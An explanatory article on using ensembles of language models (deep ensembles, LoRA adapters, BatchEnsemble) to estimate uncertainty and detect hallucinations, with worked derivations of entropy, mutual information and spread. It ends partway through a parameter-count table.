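# Ensemble diversity for uncertainty estimation and hallucination detection in language models

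## Hallucinations, uncertainty and why models are combined

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that each make a prediction for the same input, together with a rule that combines those predictions into one. Ensembles have a long record of improving accuracy. Disagreement among the members (the individual models) also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, because the combined answer is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. Disagreement could therefore help detect when a language model hallucinates, meaning that it gives a fluent answer that is false or that the text supplied to it does not support.

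A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A decoding rule picks either the most probable token or a weighted random draw and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that generating text this way changes what confidence means. A classifier produces one distribution over a fixed list of labels, whereas a written answer is a chain of distributions over an open-ended set of possible texts.

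### Two kinds of hallucination

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations by what the answer conflicts with. A factual hallucination contradicts verifiable facts. In one example, a user asks about Thomas Edison's contributions and the model replies that he developed the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's work. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the instructions or the supplied context. For example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa". If the passage itself had been wrong, a faithful summary would have repeated the mistake.

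Some researchers still use an older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, and Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses both this pair and the factual/faithfulness split. But the meaning of "extrinsic" has changed. Huang and colleagues use it for output that the source text can't verify, while Cossio uses it for output inconsistent with the training data or with reality. The factual/faithfulness split is safer, and Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, built their detection experiments around it.

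### Confident and wrong

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the option it picks. If confidence closely tracked correctness, we could easily detect hallucinations by flagging every low-confidence answer and trusting the rest.

A language model's confidence tracks its accuracy only loosely. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, found that GPT-3's average confidence could be up to 24 percentage points away from its actual accuracy. Further training can raise accuracy but still leave a model overconfident. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned LLaMA-13b on commonsense questions. The fine-tuned model answered more of them correctly than the original did with a few worked examples in its prompt, but it was overconfident in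 its wrong answers. The original model was well calibrated but often wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had already shown that the match between a neural network's confidence and its accuracy can worsen while its error rate falls.

Better training text probably won't eliminate hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if the training data contained none. In one of the paper's examples, three popular chatbots were asked for the title of a researcher's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

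### Two sources of uncertainty

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Georgia. The answer is Tbilisi if the question is about the country and Atlanta if it is about the US state, and a well-trained model should split its probability between them. This is aleatoric uncertainty: it comes from real variability in the data, and no amount of further training removes it. (The person asking could remove it by rephrasing, but then it would be a different question.)

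The question about the dissertation title, by contrast, has one right answer, and a model that has seen too little about it can only guess. Kang and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge or insufficient capacity and that more data or a better model could reduce. Their example is a model trained mostly on English and then used in a language with few written resources. They link it closely to hallucination, because a model that must produce text where it lacks knowledge is more likely to make something up.

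A single set of probabilities can't show whether a model is uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it doesn't know the answer. An even split between Tbilisi and Atlanta, the capitals of the country and the state called Georgia, looks the same as an even split between two guessed titles. This is the main reason for using more than one model.

### The deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the method that later work treats as the reference point. It appeared at a conference in 2017, well before ensembles of large language models were a practical question. The recipe is short. Take one network design, start $M$ copies from different random weights, train each copy separately on the whole training set in a different random order, and average their predicted probabilities:

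$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

Here $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of member $m$, $x$ for the input and $y$ for a possible answer. Their default was $M = 5$ members. They also tried training each member on its own random resample of the data, as is standard with decision trees, but this made results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data.

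The same two questions can be put to an ensemble of two members. On the capital of Georgia, each member puts half its probability on Tbilisi and half on Atlanta, so both are uncertain but their predictions match. On the dissertation, one member might put nearly all its probability on one title and the other nearly all on a different one. The averaged probabilities are split almost the same way in both cases, but the members disagree only on the dissertation, which points to missing knowledge. Real cases are less clear-cut.

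Separately trained networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful, because the data pull them toward the same answer. They can err differently where data are thin, because many settings of the weights fit equally well and the random start influences which one a network reaches. The experiments in *Deep Ensembles* (2019) support this explanation. Networks from different random starts made different predictions, while snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions even when their weights had moved far apart, so having different weights does not guarantee different predictions. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that researchers commonly attribute the success of deep ensembles to their networks being spread over separate regions of weight space.

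Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. No digit label is correct for a letter, so the networks should be uncertain. As more networks were added, the averaged prediction on letters became more spread out, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation and randomly switches off parts of a single network. On ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten.

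In the letter experiment, the members agreed most on the letter "I", because it looks like the digit 1. Their agreement didn't mean they were right, and the same problem occurs in language models. Huang and colleagues describe "imitative falsehoods", in which a model reproduces a misconception repeated in its training text, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb. Members that all learned from that text are unlikely to disagree about it. An ensemble can therefore expose gaps in what its members learned but is poor at detecting errors that they all learned.

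### Why the recipe doesn't scale

An ensemble of $M$ networks has $M$ times the parameters of one network and takes $M$ times the computation to run. This matters little for a digit classifier, but language models are much larger. Wang and colleagues report that a single copy of LLaMA-13b occupies 25 GB and takes about six seconds to load onto a graphics processor. Five copies would occupy 125 GB, and each would have to process every question.

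Almost nobody can afford to train several large language models from random weights, so in practice the members of an ensemble all start from the same pre-trained model. Wang and colleagues note that this removes an important source of randomness and may leave the ensemble with too little diversity to be useful.

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by such matrices and passes the result on. Training adjusts the numbers, and fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained model on a narrower task. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the numbers, so each fine-tuned version is as big as the original.

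Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation. They freeze the pre-trained matrix $W$ and train only a correction to it, which they force to be the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. The pair $BA$, usually scaled by a fixed constant, is the LoRA adapter. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as an example of a matrix dimension and 8 as a rank. For a square matrix of that size, the adapter has $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$ numbers, about 0.4% of the almost 16.8 million in $W$. Training starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so the adapted model is initially identical to the pre-trained one.

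Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 would need about 35 TB of storage, while one frozen copy with 100 adapters needs about 354 GB. For LLaMA-13b, Wang and colleagues gave the size of one adapter as 30 MB. An ensemble can therefore share one frozen model and give each member its own adapter. BatchEnsemble also shares a weight matrix among members, but rescales it for each member instead of adding to it.

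Adapters save a great deal of memory but much less arithmetic, because once they have made the members' internal vectors differ, the shared matrix has to multiply each member's vectors separately.

### How researchers score these methods

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, regardless of the model's confidence. Negative log-likelihood takes confidence into account. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over questions, so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer gives a value of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can greatly increase the average.

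Calibration error compares confidence with results. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% ought to be right. The usual version, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

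$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that guessed at random among four options and always reported 25% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated.

A detector's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off. Accuracy depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set. If 95 answers in 100 are hallucinated, a detector that flags every answer with the same score is 95% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

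An out-of-distribution test uses inputs unlike the training data, on which a good method should become less confident. The size of this difference varies a lot between papers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on commonsense questions and tested on academic ones. Arteaga and colleagues trained on questions that the accompanying passage answers and tested on questions that it doesn't. This is a narrower shift because the style of passage and question stays the same.

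### SQuAD 2.0 and MMLU

Those passages came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) presented in *Know What You Don't Know*. It combines an earlier set of answerable questions with 53,775 unanswerable ones, which crowdworkers wrote so that the passage would contain a tempting wrong answer. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, so the Act is the tempting wrong answer. About half of the wrong answers that both machines and people gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the planted ones.

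The dataset's two scores are exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. To turn the dataset into a hallucination test, Arteaga and colleagues told their models to reply "I don't know" when the passage held no answer, and counted any other reply to an unanswerable question as a faithfulness hallucination. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions, they found that 7 had an answer, so a few of the "hallucinations" in such a test are probably correct replies.

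Arteaga and colleagues also show the entropy of the ensemble's prediction at each token for a pair of answers. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across the possible tokens, and it is zero when one token has all of it. For an answer that was in the passage, "pattern recognition receptors", entropy never exceeded 0.18 bits. For an unanswerable question, the ensemble gave the false answer "Park Skaryszewski", with entropy of 2.02 bits at the first token, 0.56 at the third and almost zero elsewhere. This is a single example, but it suggests that a detector that averages over a whole answer could miss uncertainty concentrated at one token.

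Hendrycks and colleagues' MMLU benchmark avoids this complication because each answer is a single letter. The tester takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The benchmark has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Random guessing scores 25%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

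Arteaga and colleagues counted every wrong choice on MMLU as a factual hallucination, which is convenient but uses the term a little loosely. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical ones that emphasize calculation, so some of these errors are bad arithmetic rather than false beliefs about the world. The instructions also told the models to pick one of the options, which left them no way to decline.

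## How disagreement between members is measured

An ensemble's averaged prediction looks almost the same for the capital of Georgia as for the dissertation title, so telling the two cases apart requires the members' separate predictions. The usual method compares the entropy of each member's prediction with the entropy of the average.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

Let $p_m(y)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to answer $y$, and let $\bar p(y)$ be the average over all $M$ members. The entropy of a distribution, in bits, is

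$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

The entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$, is the predictive entropy, and it stands for total uncertainty. To split it, we need the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now take the divergence of each member from the average, and average that over the members:

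$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\log_2 p_m(y) - \sum_y\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(y)\Bigr)\log_2\bar p(y)$$

The double sum on the right is minus the members' mean entropy. The bracket is just $\bar p(y)$, so everything after the minus sign, with that sign included, is $H(\bar p)$. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{mean member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

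If you pick a member at random and draw an answer from it, the mutual information is the average number of bits that the answer reveals about which member it came from. It therefore can't exceed $\log_2 M$, which is 1 bit for two members and 2 bits for four. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) calls it Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls it BALD, short for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement".

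Take two members and two possible answers. If both members give (0.5, 0.5), the average is also (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 1 bit too, so mutual information is 0. If one member gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is again (0.5, 0.5) and the total is again 1 bit. But each member's entropy is now only

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469$$

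That leaves 0.531 bits of mutual information. A detector that looked only at predictive entropy would give the two cases the same score.

### Ignorance that all members share

Arteaga and colleagues call mean member entropy "aleatoric" and mutual information "epistemic". Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, call the same quantities data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. These labels are convenient, but those for mean member entropy overstate what it measures.

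Suppose both members split their probability evenly between the same two titles when asked for the dissertation title. The question has one right answer, so it has no aleatoric uncertainty. But the mean member entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero, the same as for the capital of Georgia. The decomposition attributes the uncertainty to ambiguity in the question, when it actually comes from the members not having learned the answer.

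Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a language model's average loss (its negative log-likelihood) into an irreducible part, which comes from real variability in text, and a reducible part, which is the divergence of the model's predictions from the true probabilities. A perfectly calibrated model's average loss equals its average entropy, so its entropy includes the reducible part as well. As an extreme case, they describe a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language. This model is perfectly calibrated but captures almost nothing about the language beyond these frequencies. All members of an ensemble of such models would make identical predictions, so the ensemble's mutual information would be zero.

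The argument assumes that the models are well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied a simple correction to the predicted probabilities of 45 public models, and it lowered the loss by well under 1% in every case. This is consistent with good calibration, though a better correction might have lowered the loss further. The assumption is harder to defend for fine-tuned models, since Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned LLaMA-13b was overconfident. But the example of the two titles doesn't need the assumption, and it is enough to show that low mutual information doesn't guarantee that an ensemble can answer correctly.

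Arteaga and colleagues raise the possibility that aleatoric uncertainty corresponds to faithfulness hallucinations and epistemic uncertainty to factual ones, but they report that their epistemic measurements were not diverse enough to confirm it. Even with more diverse members, the idea would be hard to test, because members that start from the same pre-trained model share its gaps in knowledge, and those gaps raise the term meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

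### Spread

Mutual information compares predictions with each other. Spread asks how much the ensemble gains from combining them: it is the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. The answer depends on how one pools. Arithmetic pooling is the plain average $\bar p$. Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

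$$p^G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_m(y)\Bigr)$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over all answers. Take logarithms of both sides and suppose that the correct answer is $y$. The spread is then

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log_2 p_m(y) + \log_2 p^G(y) = -\log_2 Z$$

The correct answer has dropped out. Geometric spread is the same whichever answer turns out to be right, so we can compute it without knowing the right answer. And since the left-hand side has the same value for every $y$, averaging it over the pool's own probabilities changes nothing. That average is

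$$\sum_y p^G(y)\Bigl[\log_2 p^G(y) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\log_2 p_m(y)\Bigr] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p^G \,\|\, p_m)$$

So geometric spread is the mean KL divergence from the pool to its members, and it is zero only when all members agree.

Arithmetic spread, unlike geometric spread, depends on which answer is correct. Suppose one member gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.5, 0.5). The arithmetic pool is (0.7, 0.3), and the spread is 0.061 bits if the first answer is correct but 0.424 bits if the second is. The geometric pool is (0.75, 0.25), and the spread is 0.161 bits in both cases. Mutual information for this pair is 0.147 bits, close to the geometric figure. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the two measures converge as the members' predictions get closer.

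Mutual information and geometric spread diverge when members confidently disagree. If one member assigns probabilities (0.999, 0.001) and another assigns (0.001, 0.999), mutual information is 0.989 bits, close to its maximum of 1, while geometric spread is almost 4 bits and would keep growing if the members became more certain. A few tokens on which members strongly disagree can therefore dominate an average of geometric spread over many tokens.

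Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer spread because it relates directly to error. The members' average loss minus the irreducible loss equals the spread plus the pool's reducible loss. They call the spread the visible part of epistemic uncertainty and the pool's reducible loss the invisible part, which includes every error the members share. The spread is easy to measure, but measuring the invisible part requires an estimate of the irreducible loss of natural text, which nobody knows precisely.

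An ensemble can have a large spread and still predict poorly. Two identical members that give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 have no spread and a pooled loss of 0.152 bits. Replacing one of them with a member that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 raises the spread to 0.737 bits and the pooled loss to 1 bit.

Comparing ensembles of different sizes requires a correction because members lie closer to their own average than to the average of a very large ensemble. For an ensemble of $S$ independently drawn members, the expected scatter around their own average is $(S-1)/S$ of the true variance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore multiply spread and mutual information by $S/(S-1)$, which is 2 for a pair and 1.25 for five members. The correction is approximate and holds only for predictions that lie close together, and they add that real members are not generally independent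 draws. It fails for the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), where doubling the mutual information of 0.531 bits gives 1.062 bits, more than the 1 bit of total uncertainty that two answers allow.

### Comparing top answers and comparing weights

The simplest measure ignores probabilities. Take two members, record the top answer of each on $N$ questions, and count how often they differ:

$$\text{disagreement}(m, n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_m(x_i) \neq \hat y_n(x_i)\bigr]$$

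Here $\hat y_m(x_i)$ is member $m$'s top answer to question $x_i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match. Averaging over all pairs measures disagreement across the whole ensemble. This measure is easy to understand and works even when a provider doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, but it treats a near-tie as a full disagreement and misses large differences in confidence.

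| Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information | Geometric spread | Top answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.737 | yes |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | yes |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.811 | 0.540 | 0.271 | 0.357 | no |

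In the last row, one member is almost certain and the other is close to guessing. A hallucination detector should detect this difference, but comparing their top answers would miss it because those answers match. In free-form text, two members can also word the same answer differently, so a detector has to group answers by meaning before comparing them.

It is also possible to skip predictions and compare the weights. One lists all the weights of each member as a single long vector, $\theta_m$, and computes the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

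$$\cos(\theta_m, \theta_n) = \frac{\theta_m \cdot \theta_n}{\lVert\theta_m\rVert\,\lVert\theta_n\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. BatchEnsemble doesn't store a full matrix for each member, so Zamyatin and colleagues multiplied the shared weights by each member's scaling vectors and compared the results.

Weight similarity can be computed without test questions, but it can be misleadingly low or high. Swapping two hidden units in one of two identical networks, together with their connections, lowers the similarity without changing any prediction. If two members share a large frozen matrix and each adds a change a tenth of the matrix's size, in unrelated directions, their cosine similarity is about 0.99 whether or not those changes affect the answers. Adapters therefore almost always have high similarity, which is little evidence that their answers agree.

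Similarity between members' weights has some use as a warning sign that their answers may also be similar. In the small digit classifiers that Zamyatin and colleagues studied, BatchEnsemble members with nearly identical weights also gave nearly identical answers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models that branched off later from a shared training run had more strongly correlated weights and less spread. But only the predictions matter for detecting hallucinations. Zamyatin and colleagues recommend reporting both predictive entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence alongside accuracy and calibration, which seems right because entropy can rise without any increase in disagreement.

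### From one token to a whole answer

On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU the answer is a single token, and the formulas above apply as they stand. A written answer $y$ of $L$ tokens has a probability that is a product:

$$P(y \mid x, \theta_m) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, \theta_m)$$

Here $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$. In principle we could compute entropy and mutual information over whole answers instead of tokens, but there are far too many answers to sum over. With Qwen3-8B's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, there are roughly $8 \times 10^{25}$ possible five-token answers.

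Malinin and Gales showed how to approximate these sums from the few answers that an ensemble generates. They divide every measure by the answer's length. Without this step, long answers look uncertain merely because they are long. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 50-token answer 0.005.

One approximation computes the entropy at each position of a generated answer and averages over positions. Another takes the negative logarithm of the answer's pooled probability and divides it by the answer's length. Given enough sampled answers, both estimate the same entropy, but on a single answer they can differ a lot. Suppose the generated token has a probability of 0.6 and forty other tokens have 0.01 each. The entropy at that position is 3.1 bits, because it also includes the forty tokens that the model didn't choose, while the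 negative logarithm of 0.6, which measures only the uncertainty of the chosen token, is 0.74 bits.

Averaging over tokens has a deeper flaw for mutual information, because it can count the same disagreement more than once. If one member always writes "Adaptive Control" as the dissertation title and the other always writes "Bayesian Design", with each word as one token, the ensemble has 1 bit of mutual information over whole titles, the maximum for two members. The token-by-token calculation also gives 1 bit for the first word, where the members disagree completely. If that word is "Adaptive", the calculation still includes the next-word prediction of the member that would have written "Bayesian". That member predicts "Design" and the other predicts "Control", which adds another bit and brings the total to 2 bits, twice the true value. The exact calculation needs answers sampled from each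 member separately, which means running the generation once per member. Malinin and Gales accept the token average as an inexact substitute that takes less computation.

They also propose reverse mutual information, which avoids the problem. It is the mean of $\text{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_m)$ over the members, the same form as geometric spread but with the arithmetic average in place of the geometric pool. Because the average $\bar p$ is the first argument, reverse mutual information can be estimated from answers sampled from the pooled ensemble, with no extra generation. Adding it to ordinary mutual information gives the mean divergence between pairs of members, another common measure of diversity.

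The two titles also illustrate two ways to pool the members' predictions. Averaging the probabilities of whole answers gives "Adaptive Control" and "Bayesian Design" a probability of one half each. Averaging at every token gives one quarter to each of them and to each of the hybrids "Adaptive Design" and "Bayesian Control", which neither member would produce. When Malinin and Gales combined ten English-to-German translation models, averaging at every token gave slightly better translations and more robust uncertainty estimates than averaging whole answers, though one would expect the hybrids to hurt. They say they don't know why.

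Their experiments suggest that the best measure depends on the task. To test whether uncertainty could flag bad translations, they used a score that is 0 for an uninformative measure and 100 for a perfect one. The pooled probability of the generated sentence, which measures total uncertainty, flagged them best, scoring 45.8 compared with 28.9 for the best measure of disagreement and 28.1 for entropy averaged over tokens.

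The ranking of the measures reversed when the same translation system received French sentences instead of English ones. It often copied the French into its output with high confidence, so total uncertainty was lower on French than on English. Its AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar input was at most 0.27, far worse than chance, while mutual information averaged over tokens reached 0.65 and reverse mutual information over whole sentences reached 0.80. This case is much like a language model confidently answering a question outside its knowledge. However, the ensemble members were separately trained networks, which differ more than members that share weights, and translation is a narrower task than open-ended question answering.

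Much of the later work on language models uses a single model instead of an ensemble. *MARS* (2024), a method for scoring generated answers, follows Kuhn and colleagues (2023) in doing this because current models are so large. With one member, the average prediction is that member's own and mutual information is always zero, so only total uncertainty is left.

### Where in an answer the disagreement lies

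Averaging also treats every token as equally informative. Malinin and Gales point out that uncertainty at the start of an answer depends more on the question, while uncertainty near the end depends more on the text already written. A false answer reported by Arteaga and colleagues, "Park Skaryszewski", fits this pattern, since most of its entropy was at the first token. They connect it to "snowballing", in which a model that has produced a hallucinated token tends to continue in the same direction.

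That answer's entropy averages 0.37 bits over its seven tokens, compared with 0.04 for the correct answer "pattern recognition receptors", so averaging still separates them. It would fail in longer text. If the same false name appeared in a 100-token answer with no uncertainty elsewhere, the average would be 0.026 bits, lower than the correct answer's. Using only the first token avoids this dilution, but it works only if the answer starts with the name. If the answer starts with "The park is called", the first token's entropy is almost uninformative. Another option is to score the whole output by its least confident token, as Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme did when translating sentences into formal commands, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

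In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) trained five LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B to write programs that search for better solutions to mathematical problems. All five adapters computed probabilities at each token of every program, whichever adapter wrote it, and the researchers calculated mutual information from these probabilities. Because most tokens in a program are indentation, brackets and keywords, on which the adapters trivially agree, they averaged only over the 7% of positions with the highest mutual information.

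If 5% of the tokens have 0.5 bits of mutual information and the rest have none, the plain average is 0.025 bits, while the average over the top 7% is 0.36 bits. The rule keeps 700 positions from a 10,000-token output and one from an answer as short as "Park Skaryszewski", so the score for short answers is the highest value.

The 7% is a rule of thumb, not a measured share of tokens on which adapters disagree. Riaz and colleagues chose it from a range that He and colleagues reported in 2025 for code generation, where a method triggered by high entropy activated in 3.95% to 11.88% of steps, depending on the model. That range concerns the entropy of single models, not disagreement between several. Riaz and colleagues used the score to reward exploration during training and never tested it on hallucinations. The right share for ordinary prose could be much smaller, since a false date or name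 may be a single token in a long paragraph.

Some evidence from outside code also suggests that disagreement is concentrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by difficulty, using the entropy of one fixed model, and found that hard tokens accounted for a growing share of the spread as models got larger. However, selecting the right tokens doesn't help if the members barely disagree anywhere. When Riaz and colleagues removed the part of their training objective that kept the adapters apart, mutual information fell almost to zero within two passes of training, even at the positions where it was highest.

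## How BatchEnsemble builds several members from one weight matrix

An ensemble can save memory by sharing weight matrices among its members, but members with identical weights would always give the same output, so each needs a few weights of its own. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave each member two vectors for every shared matrix, one to rescale the matrix's inputs and one to rescale its outputs. They tested the method mainly on image classifiers trained from random weights. Arteaga and colleagues later applied it to a pre-trained language model.

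### Two scaling vectors per member

Let $W$ be the shared weight matrix of one layer. Member $m$ has a scaling vector $r_m$ with one number for each row of $W$, and a scaling vector $s_m$ with one number for each column. (This $r_m$ has nothing to do with the rank $r$ of a LoRA adapter.) Their outer product $r_m s_m^\top$ is a table of the same size as $W$, with the number $r_{m,j}\,s_{m,l}$ in row $j$ and column $l$. Multiplying $W$ by this table entry by entry, which the symbol $\circ$ stands for, gives the member's own matrix:

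$$W_m = W \circ (r_m s_m^\top)$$

Papers on BatchEnsemble call $W$ the "slow weights" and the outer product the "fast weights".

The computer never has to build $W_m$. When member $m$ receives an input $x$, entry $j$ of the result is

$$(W_m x)_j = \sum_l W_{jl}\, r_{m,j}\, s_{m,l}\, x_l = r_{m,j}\sum_l W_{jl}\,(s_{m,l}\, x_l)$$

The factor $r_{m,j}$ is the same in every term of the sum, so it can move outside. For the whole vector this means

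$$W_m x = r_m \circ \bigl(W(s_m \circ x)\bigr)$$

The layer rescales the input by $s_m$, multiplies it by the shared matrix, and rescales the result by $r_m$. (Wen and colleagues write the layer with $W$ transposed, so in their formulas $r$ acts on the input and $s$ on the output.)

A small example gives the same answer both ways. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},\quad r = (1,\ 1.1),\quad s = (0.9,\ 1),\quad x = (1,\ 2)$$

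The long way is to build the member's matrix first and then multiply:

$$W \circ (r s^\top) = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cdot 1\cdot 0.9 & 1\cdot 1\cdot 1 \\ 0\cdot 1.1\cdot 0.9 & 3\cdot 1.1\cdot 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 3.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $x$ by this matrix gives $(1.8 + 2,\ 6.6) = (3.8,\ 6.6)$. The short way first rescales the input to $s \circ x = (0.9,\ 2)$. Multiplying that by the shared matrix gives $(3.8,\ 6)$, and rescaling by $r$ gives $(3.8,\ 6.6)$ again. Without rescaling, the layer would give $(4,\ 6)$.

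A member can only scale whole rows and columns of $W$, so it can't change one connection and leave the rest alone. In the example, the four multipliers are 0.9, 1, 0.99 and 1.1, and any three of them determine the fourth. The lower-left entry of $W$ is zero, and it stays zero in every member whatever the scaling vectors are.

### Running all members in one pass

Graphics processors handle inputs in batches. A batch is a table with one input per row, and the processor multiplies all the rows by the same matrix at once. BatchEnsemble, which is named for its use of batches, runs $M$ members on $B$ inputs by repeating the batch $M$ times, which makes $B \times M$ rows, and rescaling each copy with a different member's vectors.

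Suppose a second member has $r = (1,\ 0.9)$ and $s = (1.1,\ 1)$. The input $(1,\ 2)$ now appears twice, once for each member, and the first rescaling gives the rows $(0.9,\ 2)$ and $(1.1,\ 2)$. A single multiplication by the shared matrix turns them into $(3.8,\ 6)$ and $(4.2,\ 6)$. The second rescaling gives $(3.8,\ 6.6)$ for the first member and $(4.2,\ 5.4)$ for the second. The next layer takes these rows and repeats the steps with its own matrix and vectors. At the end, the ensemble averages the members' predicted probabilities.

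The rescaling takes little computation. For a matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it adds 8,192 multiplications per row of the batch to the 16.8 million needed for the matrix. As with LoRA adapters, though, the number of multiplications by $W$ still grows with the number of members. Repeating the batch saves time because a processor with spare capacity can process a large batch almost as quickly as a small one. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times faster than four separate networks. If four networks take four times as long as one, BatchEnsemble took about a third longer than a single network. The advantage shrinks when a single model's batch already uses most of the processor's capacity.

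Sharing weights also does not reduce the memory needed for intermediate results. The members' vectors differ after the first rescaling, so each member needs separate memory for everything computed from its own vectors.

### Counting the parameters

Let $W$ have $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Storing $M$ separate matrices takes $Mdk$ numbers, while BatchEnsemble takes $dk + M(d + k)$. The table gives the totals for four members and a 4096 by 4096 matrix. It also includes an ensemble in which each member has its own rank-8 LoRA adapter.

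| Four members built from | Numbers stored | Addition to one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Separate matrices | 67,108,864 | 300% |
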